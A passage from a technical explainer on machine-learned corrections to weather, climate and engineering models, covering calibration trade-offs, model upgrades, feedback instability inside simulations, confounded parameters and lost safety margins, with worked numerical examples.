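| EMOS | Weighted CRPS | 45% lower | 14% higher | 0.09% worse |
| Regression network | Tail penalty | 2% lower | 16% higher | 0.12% worse |
| Regression network | Weighted CRPS | 49% lower | 10% lower | 0.11% worse |
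| Generative network | Tail penalty | 57% lower | 42% higher | 0.98% worse |
| Generative network | Weighted CRPS | 49% lower | 1% lower | 0.15% worse |

The 187% increase overstates the deterioration because the EMOS forecasts started with a small overall error. In absolute terms, the tail improved by more than the overall calibration deteriorated. This trade-off arises because EMOS has few parameters to adjust. If a straight line fits light winds well but strong winds badly, moving it towards the strong winds worsens the fit for the light ones. A network can fit a curve instead, and so avoid much of the trade-off.

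Dutch results show the same difference more starkly. In *Improving Statistical Postprocessing for Extreme Wind Speeds using Tuned Weighted Scoring Rules*, Hakvoort, François and colleagues (2025) corrected two-day winter wind forecasts from a single model run. They evaluated the corrected forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared gap between an event's stated probability and its outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if it didn't). A linear correction trained only on the part of the distribution above 12 m/s gave better probabilities for winds above 15 m/s, but at lower wind speeds its Brier score was up to about 50% worse than an ordinary linear correction's.

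Hakvoort and colleagues used a gentler weighting with convolutional networks and averaged the forecasts of ten networks. Forecasts improved above 12 m/s and did not get noticeably worse below it. Above 17 m/s, however, the linear correction trained only on strong winds scored best. Estimates at such speeds are very uncertain because there are few observations. The British results are also limited because there were too few observations to study thresholds above 12.5 m/s, which is only a strong breeze.

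Weighting cannot add information that the base forecast lacks. On 30 June 2022, temperatures in central Japan exceeded 39 °C. Inoue and Kawabata's corrected ensemble enlarged the hot area in the three-day forecast but still underestimated the peak. They attribute this to the network itself and the coarse input. Their design also caps each corrected temperature at 3 °C above the highest surface temperature that the same ensemble member forecasts anywhere in the region. Like the clips in the previous section, this cap prevents absurd values, but it can also exclude a record temperature that really occurs.

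### Several places at once

Correcting the forecast for each place separately can make each one calibrated but still leave the probabilities of events across several places wrong. Suppose two neighbouring towns each have a 10% chance of severe frost on a given night. If the frosts are independent, the chance that both towns get one is 1%. If they always occur together because the same cold air reaches both towns, the chance is 10%. Someone running gritting lorries for both towns needs this joint probability, which the separate forecasts don't provide.

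The mathematics separates the two kinds of information. By Sklar's theorem, which *COBASE* (2025) uses as its starting point, any joint distribution can take the form

F(x₁, …, x_d) = C(F₁(x₁), …, F_d(x_d))

where F₁ to F_d are the distributions for the separate places or variables, and C, the copula, describes how they vary together. EMOS corrects F₁ to F_d one by one. When forecasters then draw random values from each, they lose the dependence in C.

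Ensemble copula coupling restores the dependence found in the raw ensemble. For each place, the forecaster takes as many values from the corrected distribution as there are raw members, then assigns them so that each member keeps its rank. *Ensemble Copula Coupling as a Multivariate Discrete Copula Approach* gives a 2013 example with a 50-member ECMWF forecast for Berlin and Hamburg. The table uses three members and invented temperatures in °C.

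| Member | Raw Berlin | Raw Hamburg | Corrected Berlin | Corrected Hamburg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 19 | 19.5 | 18 |
| B | 18 | 15 | 17 | 13.5 |
| C | 22 | 17 | 22 | 16 |

Member B is the coldest in both cities, so it receives the lowest corrected value in each. Member A is in the middle in Berlin and the warmest in Hamburg, and it keeps those ranks. This step only reorders the values, so each city's distribution and calibration do not change.

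Here the corrected system does inherit a property from the base model, the rank order of its members, but this is useful only if that order is realistic. *Uncertainty Quantification in Complex Simulation Models Using Ensemble Copula Coupling* (2013) argues that a physics-based model can fairly be expected to produce a realistic order, but advises checking it against observations. Rain is a particular difficulty because members can tie. If 30 of 50 members forecast no rain, they all share the lowest rank, and *Statistical Postprocessing for Weather Forecasts* (2020) warns that breaking such ties at random can create unrealistic jumps between neighbouring places.

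The Schaake shuffle takes the rank order from past observations instead of the raw ensemble, as *Generative machine learning methods for multivariate ensemble post-processing* (2022) describes. This avoids errors in the raw ensemble's dependence, but in its basic form it ignores today's weather pattern. *Score-optimized copula coupling for multivariate ensemble post-processing* (2026) proposes learning the order by minimising a score. The dependence then no longer comes from the physics, so forecasters have to validate it like any other learned part.

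Correcting whole members can avoid the reordering step. Inoue and Kawabata corrected each member's entire temperature map at once, and a score that compares temperature differences between pairs of places improved by about 75%. But their network corrected only surface temperature, so the result does not show that corrected temperatures still fit the same member's rain or wind.

### When the base model changes

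An upgrade that improves the base model can make the corrected forecast worse. Suppose the old model is 1 °C too warm on average, and the correction subtracts 1 °C. The upgrade removes the warm bias, but the correction still subtracts 1 °C, so the published forecast becomes 1 °C too cold. If the remaining random error has a standard deviation of 1.5 °C, the root-mean-square error of the published forecast rises from 1.5 to

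√(1.5² + 1²) ≈ 1.8 °C

That is as large as the uncorrected old model's error. The upgraded model alone would have an error of 1.5 °C.

The stated uncertainty can also become outdated. In the EMOS example, suppose an upgrade raises the ensemble variance from 1 to 1.6, which matches the variance of the actual errors. The old formula now gives a variance of 0.4 + 1.2 × 1.6 = 2.32, so the forecasts are too wide and their 90% intervals cover about 95% of observations.

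Even a small upgrade to a weather model can make a correction fitted to the old version fail. In *Correcting for Model Changes in Statistical Postprocessing*, Demaeyer and Vannitsem (2019) used a simplified atmosphere in which they knew the truth exactly. The true friction coefficient was 0.10, the old model used 0.12, and the upgraded model used 0.11. A linear correction fitted to the old model completely failed to correct the new one. They also estimated the new correction's coefficients from the old forecasts and the known change in the equations. This worked for lead times up to about four days, but the change must be fairly small and modellers must be able to express it mathematically.

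The most direct solution is to rerun the new model on past dates and refit the correction to the results. ECMWF and the US National Weather Service produce hundreds of these reruns, called reforecasts, every week. Reforecasts can cover many seasons and include rare events, but they take computing time that could otherwise be used to run a better model, such as one with a finer grid.

Another method, which takes less computing, continually refits the correction to recent forecasts. With a 40-day window and the 1 °C bias above, the correction still subtracts 0.75 °C ten days after the upgrade and 0.5 °C after twenty. It reaches zero only after 40 days, when the last forecast from the old model leaves the window. With a shorter window, the correction adapts faster but is fitted to fewer cases and hardly any extremes.

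Weather services can also train a correction on forecasts from several model versions, with inputs that identify the version. Primo, Schulz and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of Model Output Statistics and Neural Networks to Postprocess Wind Gusts*, tried this at the German weather service, which replaced its regional model in February 2021. Their networks received inputs that switch from 0 to 1 at each major model change. In forecasts for July 2022 to June 2023, networks trained on data since 2017 did slightly better than networks trained only on data from the new model. A simple EMOS correction did better in preliminary tests when trained only on data since the last update.

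The networks in that test had about 16 months of forecasts from the new model to learn from. On the first day after an upgrade, they would have none. The new switch would never have been on during training, so the networks would not have learned how to respond to it.

Parallel runs help close this gap. ECMWF began distributing test forecasts from a new version of its physics-based model with the 18 February 2026 run, while the old version remained in operation. It switched to the new version on 12 May, after warning users that the changes could critically affect their processing chains. ECMWF told all users to test the new data but kept each test file for only about five days, so anyone who wanted to refit a correction had to save the forecasts as they arrived. A record from February to May also contains no summer, so users still need reforecasts or older data for that season.

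ECMWF also refits its own corrections, updating the decision trees in its ecPoint post-processing with every new model version, which matters most when changes to the model's physics affect rainfall (ECMWF, 2026). The May upgrade fundamentally changed how the model represents convection, the rising air that produces showers and thunderstorms.

A service can refit a post-processing correction to stored forecasts without rerunning the base model, whereas a correction inside the forecast model also changes the model's later states. Evidence of calibration for either kind applies only to one version of the base model paired with one version of the correction, so approval needs change control for the pair. This evidence can soon become outdated. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) tested corrections to wind forecasts from ECMWF's physics-based and AI ensembles between July and November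 2025. By May 2026, ECMWF had replaced both base models with new versions.

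## What happens when the correction feeds back into the simulation?

An in-loop correction changes the state from which the base model takes its next step, so a small mistake can grow over hundreds of steps. Offline performance, which is accuracy on stored data, does not show whether this will happen. To find out, engineers have to measure online performance, which is the accuracy of the simulation while the correction runs inside it.

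The two can differ because stored data usually come from runs without the correction. At the first step, the network receives a state like those in the stored data. Its output changes the simulation slightly, and the network receives the changed state at the next step. After enough steps, the simulation can reach conditions unlike any in the stored data. The network's output may be wrong there, and a wrong output can push the simulation even further from those data.

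### How a small slope becomes a large error

Suppose a simulation tracks a single temperature, and eₙ is its error after n steps. The base model damps errors, multiplying them by 0.98 at each step. The correction has a slope of 0.03, so it adds 0.03 °C for every degree by which the state is already too warm. Together they give

eₙ₊₁ = 0.98eₙ + 0.03eₙ = 1.01eₙ

After 500 steps, the error has grown by a factor of 1.01⁵⁰⁰, or about 145. An initial error of 0.1 °C becomes 14.5 °C, whereas the base model alone would have reduced it to almost nothing.

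An offline test could easily miss this, because when the state is 0.1 °C too warm, the harmful part of the correction is only 0.003 °C. The same correction might also remove a steady bias of 0.05 °C per step, which would make it look excellent on stored data. Without the correction, the damping would eventually balance that bias, and the error would settle at 0.05 / 0.02 = 2.5 °C. The correction removes the damping along with the bias, so the error has no limit.

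In this example, the corrected model still damps errors if the correction's slope stays below 0.02. Clipping gives weaker protection. If code limits the correction to c per step, the error it causes can build up to c / 0.02 = 50c, so a clip of 0.1 °C allows an extra error of 5 °C. In post-processing, the same clip would allow only 0.1 °C. The 50c bound also requires a base model that damps errors. In weather models, small differences between two runs tend to grow even without a correction, so clipping the correction at each step gives no useful bound on the error after several days.

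### ECMWF's hybrid weather model

In October 2026, Farchi and colleagues reported a detailed test of their in-loop correction, which adds a network's output to each step of ECMWF's physics-based weather model. The network has 1.2 million weights and processes one vertical column of the atmosphere at a time. It corrects temperature, surface pressure and two quantities that describe the wind. In forecasts, it recalculates the correction every three hours, which adds less than 3% to the computation.

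The researchers first trained the network offline on analysis increments. A weather service regularly combines a short forecast with new observations to produce an analysis, its best estimate of the atmosphere at that time. The increment is the analysis minus the forecast, so if the analysis is 0.2 °C cooler than the forecast, the increment is −0.2 °C.

An increment reflects error that has built up over an assimilation window, the period covered by one batch of observations, but the corrected model needs the error made in a single step. Farchi and colleagues therefore divided the network's output by the number of steps in the window, which assumes that error builds up at a constant rate. They consider this assumption the main weakness of offline training.

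In the scalar example, suppose the base model adds an error b at each of 60 steps. If it damps errors by a factor of 0.98 per step, the total after 60 steps is about 35b. Dividing by 60 gives a per-step correction of 0.59b, which is too weak. If errors instead grow by 1% per step, the total is about 82b, and the correction is 36% too strong.

The researchers tested the offline-trained network on 183 ten-day forecasts, started every 48 hours throughout 2025. The network reduced forecast error by at most about 4%, and the benefit peaked after one or two days and then faded. On stored data, a very similar network had explained about 25% of the variance in the temperature increments.

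These percentages are not directly comparable. Explaining 25% of the variance reduces the root-mean-square error by 1 − √0.75, or about 13%, so the figures to compare are 13% and 4%. Feedback is probably not the only cause of the remaining gap. Forecasts also go wrong because their starting states are slightly wrong, and a perfect correction of the model would not remove that error.

Bach (2026), in *Analysis increments for model bias diagnosis and correction*, analyses another problem with this kind of training. The analysis removes only part of the forecast's error, and the remainder carries over into the next forecast. Suppose the base model adds a bias b in each cycle and carries forward 90% of any existing error, while the analysis removes 20% of the forecast error. The forecast error then settles at the value E for which

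E = 0.9 × 0.8 × E + b

This gives E ≈ 3.6b. The average increment is −0.2E, or about −0.71b, so a correction fitted to it removes 71% of the bias.

Modellers can rerun the corrected system and fit a further correction to the new increments. In this example, two rounds leave 8% of the bias. Bach proves that, for a linear model with a constant bias, repeating the procedure removes all the observable bias. Some bias can remain in combinations of variables that no instrument measures. When the bias depends on the state, a constant correction can increase the mismatch with observations. Bach knows of no study on whether repeated rounds of a learned correction converge.

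### Training inside the loop

To account for feedback, Farchi and colleagues continued the training with the weather model running. They used four-dimensional variational assimilation (4D-Var). This method normally searches for the starting state whose forecast best fits the observations in a window, without moving too far from an earlier estimate. In their modified version, the starting state was fixed at ECMWF's own analysis, and the search adjusted the network's weights to minimise

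J(p) = ‖p − p₀‖² / 2σ² + ½ Σₖ ‖yₖ − Hₖ(xₖ(p))‖²

The first term keeps the weights p close to their previous values p₀, and σ sets how freely they can move. In the second term, yₖ is the set of observations at time k, and xₖ(p) is the state of the corrected simulation at that time. Hₖ converts that state into what the instruments would measure, and more accurate observations get more weight. Since xₖ(p) comes from running the corrected model, the search accounts for how each correction affects later steps.

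The researchers first worked through ten months of 2024 in date order, updating the weights and launching a forecast after each window. With 48-hour windows, errors in the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface, a standard measure of large-scale flow, fell by more than 10% for forecasts up to three days ahead. With 12-hour windows, the forecasts were generally worse than those from the offline-trained network.

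The 10% gain came from a set-up that forecasters could not use in real time. Each forecast started three hours into its window, so a 48-hour window included observations from the 45 hours after the forecast began. The network had therefore learned from some of the weather it was helping to predict.

When the researchers tested weights saved during training on forecasts for 2025, the gain disappeared. Results worsened steadily as training continued, with both the 48-hour and the 12-hour windows. The network had adapted to the weather in the latest windows instead of learning errors that recur from year to year. Training inside the loop therefore does not guarantee good online performance in new weather.

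Farchi and colleagues fixed this by no longer training in date order. They divided 2024 into 48-hour windows and picked eight at random. They calculated a change to the weights for each window, applied the average of the eight changes, and repeated this with other windows. Averaging reduces the influence of any one week's weather. Forecasts for 2025 now improved as training continued, though not at every step. Using one random window at a time also helped, but the results were much noisier.

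Deterministic learned weather models often score well partly by smoothing their forecasts, because a blurred storm is penalized less than a sharp storm in the wrong place. To check for this, the researchers compared the total kinetic energy of the wind at 500 hPa in the corrected and uncorrected forecasts for January and February 2025. The two were visually indistinguishable after both five and ten days, which suggests that the base model's realistic variability survived, at least by this measure.

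The correction was switched off between 30° south and 30° north, which is half of the Earth's surface, because it made forecasts there worse. The largest remaining deteriorations were still in the tropics. The network added nothing there, so the harm presumably spread from the corrected latitudes through the model's own winds and waves. The same kind of interaction can also help. Forecasts of the 500 hPa height improved, although the network does not correct that variable. Engineers therefore have to test an in-loop correction in places and on variables that it never changes directly.

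Farchi and colleagues expect the weather model's errors to change gradually from one upgrade to the next, which would let ECMWF adjust an old network instead of starting again. In Demaeyer and Vannitsem's friction experiment, however, a modest upgrade made an old correction fail, which is a reason to test that expectation after every upgrade.

### Corrections in climate models

Ten-day forecasts are too short to reveal slow drift, but climate modellers have run similar corrections for years of simulated time. Kwa, Clark and colleagues (2022), in *Machine-learned climate model corrections from a global storm-resolving model*, corrected a model with a 200 km grid so that it behaved more like one with a 3 km grid. They first ran the coarse model while continually pulling it towards the fine one, a technique known as nudging. If a is a variable in the coarse model and ā is its value in the fine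 model, the nudge is

−(a − ā) / τ

with τ set to three hours. When the coarse model is 0.6 °C too warm, for example, the nudge cools it by 0.2 °C per hour. A network learned to predict these nudges for temperature and humidity, and then took their place in runs without the fine model. A second network corrected the radiation reaching the surface.

Over a year, the corrected model's errors were 9–25% smaller for the average pattern of rain over land and 6–25% smaller for land temperature. A five-year run also kept a steady seasonal cycle of rain. But the corrected runs developed new biases about as large as the old model's. The air over the rainiest parts of the tropical oceans became too dry, the main tropical circulation weakened, and there was too little extreme rain.

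When Kwa and colleagues added corrections to the wind to improve the circulation, temperature errors grew quickly within a week and the simulation eventually became unstable. They had limited the temperature correction to three times the largest value in the training data, or 0.002 °C per second. This limit still allows a correction of about 7 °C per hour, so it blocks absurd outputs but does little to keep the simulated climate accurate.

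A simpler correction depends only on the calendar and the time of day. In *Benefits of Deterministic and Stochastic Tendency Adjustments in a Climate Model*, Chapman and Berner (2023) calculated average wind corrections from 2011–2019 and added them to simulations of 1982–2010. Upper-level west–east winds improved by about 30% and rainfall over land by about 20%, although the corrections acted only on the wind. In the scalar example, such a correction has a slope of zero and leaves the damping factor at 0.98. In a full climate model, it can still move the simulation into conditions where errors grow differently. The average correction made a low-pressure system over the North Pacific too deep, and adding random variations to the correction fixed this.

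Chapman and Berner also explain why modellers accept the risks of feedback. If the sea around Indonesia is too cold in a model, the model lacks the thunderstorms that should form there and their effects on weather thousands of kilometres away. An in-loop correction can make the model produce the missing storms, whereas post-processing can only adjust the finished temperatures and rainfall. *A State-Dependent Model-Error Representation for Online Climate Model Bias Correction* (Chapman and Berner, 2024) later used a convolutional network to make the correction depend on the model's state. This reduced rainfall biases over land by 25–35%, depending on the season, and clearly outperformed calendar-based corrections.

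Training on states that the corrected model produces can close much of the gap between offline and online performance. In *Machine learning for online sea ice bias correction within global ice-ocean simulations*, Gregory, Bushuk and colleagues (2023) used a network to correct sea ice every five days and compared the results with data assimilation, which pulls the simulation towards real observations. In tests on 2018–2022, the offline-trained network achieved 45% of assimilation's error reduction in the Arctic and 71% in the Antarctic.

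The researchers then reran 1982–2017 with both the network and assimilation switched on. The remaining assimilation increments showed what the network was still missing in the states it had helped to create. The researchers retrained the network on the combined corrections and repeated the process, for three rounds in all. The network then achieved 93% of assimilation's error reduction in the Arctic and 107% in the Antarctic, without using observations during the test. However, the area of Antarctic ice often jumped when the network applied its correction every five days, so a correction can reduce average errors while making a simulation less smooth over time.

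### When a network replaces the cloud physics

Some of the clearest failures come from networks that replace part of a climate model, such as all the heating and moistening from clouds, rather than adjust an existing estimate. Their crash rates are a poor guide to those of small corrections, but the feedback works the same way.

A correction that is more accurate offline can perform worse inside the simulation. Brenowitz, Henn and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Learning Climate Model Dynamics*, trained a neural network and a random forest, which averages many decision trees, on the same data. Offline, the network explained more of the variance at every height. Inside the climate model, the network crashed the simulation after about seven days, while the forest completed the ten-day test. Until the crash, the network's run gave the best forecasts of the 500 hPa height. A forest can output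 only averages of its training examples, which limits the harm it can do in unfamiliar states.

*Stable Machine-Learning Parameterization of Subgrid Processes in a Comprehensive Atmospheric Model* (Hu, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar problem with a larger network. Within months, the temperature error passed 10 K. The simulation contained liquid cloud where the air was too cold for liquid water, and ice cloud in the stratosphere. The training data contained no such clouds, and the network did not remove them.

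Two physical rules largely fixed this. One divides cloud into liquid and ice by temperature, and the other deletes cloud above the tropopause, the top of the lowest layer of the atmosphere. With both rules, the temperature error stayed around 2 K, and the simulation remained stable for five years. Yet on stored data, networks with and without the liquid–ice rule had similar scores overall, so a team choosing between them by those scores would have had little reason to prefer the stable one.

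Stability has since become much easier to achieve. In *Crowdsourcing the Frontier* (2025), Lin, Hu and colleagues trained 90 networks, combining six designs inspired by earlier work and a public competition with five training set-ups and three random starts. Most ran stably for years. Adding more input variables improved every design's offline accuracy, but the design with the best offline accuracy crashed within ten simulated days when given the extra inputs. Another design, which had drifted badly with fewer inputs, had the lowest temperature errors with more. In some set-ups, one random start crashed after several years while the others kept running, so testing one trained network does not show that a retrained copy will be stable.

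More recent simulations have run longer. Sarauer, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *From stable online coupling to decade-long climate simulations*, replaced the cloud physics in a German climate model with networks trained on 12 days of high-resolution data. The simulations stayed stable for ten years, but this required repeated tests inside the model and rules to prevent negative amounts of water and excessively large changes. They were about as realistic as the original model's but did not reduce its average biases. *Beyond the Training Data* (2025) reports at least 20 years of stability for networks trained with random noise added to their inputs. The model also switches back to a conventional scheme when the network's confidence is low, as a safeguard against extrapolation.

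Offline scores are still useful for rejecting poor designs. In *climt-paraformer* (2026), networks that used too many earlier time steps were less accurate offline and less stable online. The paper describes one type of crash as typical of small biases that accumulate unnoticed until the simulation crosses a stability threshold. A simulation may therefore run for a long time without visible trouble and then crash, so a five-year test is weak evidence that a fifty-year simulation will remain stable.

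### Building stability into the correction

Engineers can also restrict the form of the learned term so that its errors cannot grow without limit. *Learning Data-Driven Stable Corrections of Dynamical Systems* (2023) does this for the temperature of the oil that cools a power transformer, using data from the French grid operator. The base model is a standard thermal calculation based on the air temperature and the electrical load. The correction predicts d, the difference between the measured temperature and the base model's, from one hour to the next:

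dₙ₊₁ = dₙ + Δt (g dₙ + h)

Here Δt is the time step, and g and h are the outputs of two networks. The design requires g to be zero or negative so that it pulls the difference back towards zero.

The base model never receives the corrected temperature, so its original output stays available. The feedback is inside the correction, which uses its last prediction to make the next one. An unconstrained version of the correction gave excellent predictions when it received the true difference every hour, but extremely bad ones when it had to continue from its own predictions.

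The table shows the constrained versions' average error, in °C, on the last 20% of the measurements. In the linear version, g depends only on the inputs, while in the nonlinear version it also depends on d.

| Learned term | With the linear thermal model | With the nonlinear thermal model | Without a physical model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.25 | 3.91 | – |
| Linear | 3.14 | 1.62 | 2.17 |
| Nonlinear | 1.52 | 1.44 | 1.72 |

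The constraint limits runaway errors but does not ensure accuracy. The linear correction barely improved the linear thermal model, and the combination was less accurate than a learned model that used no physics.

The requirement on g also doesn't quite guarantee that the difference dₙ stays bounded. The multiplier on dₙ is 1 + Δt g. If g is below −2/Δt, the multiplier is below −1, and the difference alternates in sign and grows. If g is exactly zero, a steady nonzero h makes the difference grow indefinitely. Guaranteeing a bound requires limits on both networks. For example, if the multiplier always stays between −0.9 and 0.9 and Δt h never exceeds 0.5 °C in size, a difference that starts at zero can never exceed 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 5 °C in size. The paper proposes enforcing the sign of g with a penalty during training, which is weaker than building the limit into the code.

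If the corrected temperature did return to the base model, engineers would have to analyse the two together, as they do for controllers, because two parts that are each stable can form an unstable loop. In the scalar example, the base model multiplies errors by 0.98 and the correction multiplies them by 0.03. Either factor alone would make errors shrink, but together they add up to 1.01, so errors grow.

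## Can the correction be trusted outside the conditions it was fitted to?

A correction deserves trust outside its training conditions only if engineers have a separate reason to expect the same kind of error there. They often do have a separate reason to trust the base model. In the furnace example, the temperature readings ran from 200 °C to 900 °C, but energy conservation also holds at 1,400 °C, so the heat-flow equation has some support there even without a test. A network trained on the code's errors between 200 °C and 900 °C has no such support, and its output at 1,400 °C depends on how its fitted curve happens to continue.

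Most physics codes also contain numbers fitted to data, so they too can be wrong outside the conditions they were fitted to. If engineers measured the wall's conductivity only up to 900 °C, their value may be wrong at 1,400 °C. Even within the tested range, a fitted number can be wrong without anyone noticing, because a correction can hide the mistake.

### When a correction hides a wrong parameter

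Statisticians write a measurement z as the sum of three parts:

z = η(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε

Here x stands for the conditions, θ for the base model's parameters, η for its output and ε for measurement noise. The term δ is the model discrepancy, the systematic gap between the base model and reality. It plays the same role as the correction g in y = f(x) + g(x). This approach goes back to Kennedy and O'Hagan's *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models* (2001), which applied it to data from a nuclear radiation release at Tomsk. Their full version also multiplies η by a fitted constant. They represented δ as a Gaussian process, a flexible curve that follows the data where there are any and returns to a preset average, usually zero, where there are none.

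For any value of θ, setting the correction δ to reality minus η(x, θ) makes the sum match reality perfectly. Measurements alone therefore cannot distinguish a wrong parameter from missing physics, a problem statisticians call confounding.

Jenný Brynjarsdóttir and Anthony O'Hagan studied the problem in 2014 with a "simple machine" that turns effort x into work. The base model is θx, where θ is the machine's efficiency without friction, and the true value of θ is 0.65. Friction reduces the actual work to

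0.65x / (1 + 0.05x)

The table shows the correction that each of two values of θ would need. Suppose the measurements stop at x = 4.

| Effort x | Actual work | Model with θ = 0.65 | Correction needed | Model with θ = 0.55 | Correction needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.65 | −0.03 | 0.55 | +0.07 |
| 4 | 2.17 | 2.60 | −0.43 | 2.20 | −0.03 |
| 10 | 4.33 | 6.50 | −2.17 | 5.50 | −1.17 |

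Both versions can fit perfectly up to x = 4. An engineer might even prefer θ = 0.55, the wrong efficiency, because it needs smaller corrections.

If the engineer ignores discrepancy and fits a straight line, the estimate of θ depends on where the measurements lie. In *Inverting an Imperfect Model* (O'Hagan, 2014), the estimate with unlimited data would be 0.605 for efforts between 0.1 and 2, 0.565 for efforts between 0.1 and 4, and 0.529 for efforts between 2 and 6. More data only makes the engineer more confident in the wrong value. With 91 measurements between 2 and 6, the estimate is 0.528 with a standard deviation of 0.007, and the true value is about 17 standard deviations away.

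Adding a discrepancy with a vague prior, which assumes little about its shape, makes the stated uncertainty much wider but does not fix the estimate. With 31 measurements, the average estimate is about 0.53, which is further from the truth than the straight line's 0.57. The vague prior treats positive and negative discrepancies as equally likely, but friction can only reduce the work.

Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan then used some knowledge of friction to constrain the discrepancy. They required it to be zero and flat at zero effort, and to slope downwards at efforts of 0.5 and 1.5. The estimate rose to about 0.64.

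A model can predict well inside the data range even if its parameter is wrong. At x = 1.5, the model with a vague discrepancy predicts well and improves with more data, because the discrepancy makes up for the wrong θ. At x = 6, more data does not help, since all of it lies below 4. O'Hagan notes that the prediction is still acceptable at 6 but gets worse further out, where the discrepancy has returned to zero and only the fitted base model remains. With θ = 0.53, the base model predicts 5.3 at x = 10, while the actual work is 4.33.

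Finding the true parameter would not be enough either. With θ = 0.65 and no correction, the prediction at x = 10 is 6.5, which is worse than the 5.3 predicted with the wrong parameter, because the wrong value partly compensated for the missing friction. To extrapolate well, the engineer needs both the right efficiency and some knowledge of how friction behaves at high effort. O'Hagan calls the second requirement "seriously challenging".

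Teams that add a network to an existing model face the same problem in two forms. If they freeze the base model first, its fitted parameters may already compensate for physics the model leaves out. If they train the parameters and the network together, errors in one can offset errors in the other, and testing on data from the same range will not detect this. Measuring the parameter separately avoids the confounding. For the simple machine, this could mean a test at very low effort, where friction hardly matters.

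### Using knowledge about the missing physics

Even rough knowledge can help. *Physical Parameter Calibration* (Li and Xiong, 2022) splits the discrepancy into a part that remains at the true parameter value and a part caused by using the wrong value. It separates them by fixing the average of the remaining part over a chosen range of conditions, usually at zero.

One of their examples is a ball that falls for a second, with a base model that ignores air resistance. The true gravitational acceleration is 10 m/s², but the best-fitting value is 7.4. If the modeller assumes that the remaining discrepancy averages zero over the whole second, the value rises only to 7.8. A modeller who knows that air resistance is weakest at the start, when the ball is slow, can apply the assumption only to the first half-second. This gives 8.9, which is closer but still 11% too low.

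Prior knowledge about the model's error can also be built into the stated uncertainty. *Bayesian model-data comparison incorporating theoretical uncertainties* (2025) describes a discrepancy that is exactly zero at x = 0 and has a standard deviation of c·xʳ elsewhere, where the data help to set c and r. With c = 0.02 and r = 2, the standard deviation is 0.02 at x = 1, 0.32 at x = 4 and 2 at x = 10. The prediction at x = 10 may still be wrong, but its stated uncertainty is about the right size.

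A recent industrial test shows that a corrected model can extrapolate well. The mirrors in the machines that print advanced computer chips reflect less light after heating. Li and Xiong (2026), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation*, fitted several methods to data from mirrors heated to 400 degrees or less, then predicted the reflectance of mirrors heated to between 400 and 500 degrees. For scale, the base model gives an undamaged mirror a reflectance of 0.68. Kennedy and O'Hagan's approach had a root-mean-square error of 0.030. The new method, which extends the split described above with a term for curved effects of the parameters, had an error of 0.011, and its 90% intervals contained every test measurement.

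Another method in the same test defines the right parameter as the one that best fits the data. Its parameter estimates looked precise, but its error was 0.113 and its 90% intervals contained none of the measurements. A precise estimate within the data range is therefore no evidence that a model will extrapolate well. The new method predicted well, but the test extended the temperature range by only 100 degrees. Nobody knows the mirrors' true parameters, so accurate predictions are only indirect evidence that the new method found them.

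### How a more accurate correction can remove a safety margin

Engineers build a safety margin into many models. A network trained to match the average measurement removes this margin because it adds to the training error.

Suppose a structural model overestimates the stress in an offshore platform's leg by 20% on average. For a given prediction, the actual stress varies around its average with a standard deviation of 7.5%. The stress limit is 250 megapascals (MPa), and operators may keep working until the predicted stress reaches it. When the model predicts 250 MPa, the actual stress averages

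250 / 1.2 ≈ 208 MPa

with a standard deviation of about 16 MPa. The limit is 2.67 standard deviations above the average, so if the variation follows a normal distribution, the stress exceeds the limit in about 0.4% of such cases.

Engineers train a network on sensor data to remove the 20% overestimate. The corrected predictions are right on average and much closer to the measurements. But when the corrected system predicts 250 MPa, the actual stress also averages 250 MPa, so it exceeds the limit about half the time. If the approval allowed operation up to a predicted 250 MPa, it relied on a margin that the correction has removed.

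The engineers can restore the margin by adding 2.67 × 7.5% = 20% to the corrected prediction, but this returns them to the original model. They can justify a smaller margin only if the network also reduces the scatter by predicting how the stress varies from case to case. If this cuts the standard deviation from 7.5% to 4%, a margin of 2.67 × 4% ≈ 11% gives the same 0.4%.

Even this calculation covers only the kinds of variation in the sensor data. The original margin may also allow for corrosion, a faulty weld or a storm worse than any since the sensors were installed. An engineer at Lundin Energy Norway, quoted by the assurance company DNV, says that conventional structural simulations look conservative compared with sensor data, but models based on sensor data miss dangerous behaviour that has not happened yet. The engineer thinks neither supports decisions properly, so operators fall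 back on conservatism. DNV proposes combining physical and data-driven models, but its account describes a research programme and reports no results.

A team that knows which direction of error is safe can build in a margin by shifting the learned part's output in that direction. *A High Probability Safety Guarantee for Shifted Neural Network Surrogates* does this for the braking model mentioned earlier, where overestimating the distance is safe. The method compares the network with the reference model on a sample of cases. It then bounds the probability that the network underestimates the distance, using Bernstein-type inequalities, which limit how far a sample average is likely to lie from the true average. If that probability is too high, the engineers shift the output further. They also train the network with a loss function designed to limit how much accuracy the shift removes.

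A bound of this kind applies to new cases that resemble the sample. If the network imitates a code, engineers can extend the sample to heavier trains or wetter rails by running the code again. Extending the sample for a correction that brings a model closer to reality would take new measurements, and engineers can't collect those for a once-in-a-century storm until one happens. The bound is also on the difference between the network and the reference model, so the result is only as safe as that model.

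### Switching off the correction in unfamiliar conditions

Engineers can also try to detect unfamiliar conditions and switch the correction off. Sanford, Clark and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the predictions of ML-corrected climate models with novelty detection*, tested this early on with a climate model like the one that Kwa and colleagues corrected. At each step, the corrected model changes a column of the atmosphere at the rate

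f(x) + w(x)·g(x)

where w(x) is 1 if the column resembles the training data and 0 if it does not.

The researchers had no examples of unfamiliar columns to learn from, so they used methods that need only familiar ones. The simpler is a range check, which sets w to 0 if the temperature at any height is outside the range of the training data. The other is a one-class support vector machine, which scores each column by its similarity to selected training examples and sets w to 0 if the score is lower than every training column's score.

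The table shows errors in one-year averages, measured against a simulation on a much finer grid. The crashed run's averages cover only 38 days.

| Simulation | Share of columns with correction off | Temperature error (K) | Rain error (mm/day) | Water vapour error (kg/m²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 100% | 2.09 | 1.78 | 2.79 |
| Correction without winds, no detector | 0% | 1.86 | 1.43 | 3.31 |
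| Correction without winds, learned detector | 2.5% | 1.97 | 1.49 | 3.65 |
| Correction with winds, no detector (crashed) | 0% | 2.43 | 3.39 | 5.33 |
| Correction with winds, range check | 35.7% | 5.15 | 3.57 | 10.14 |
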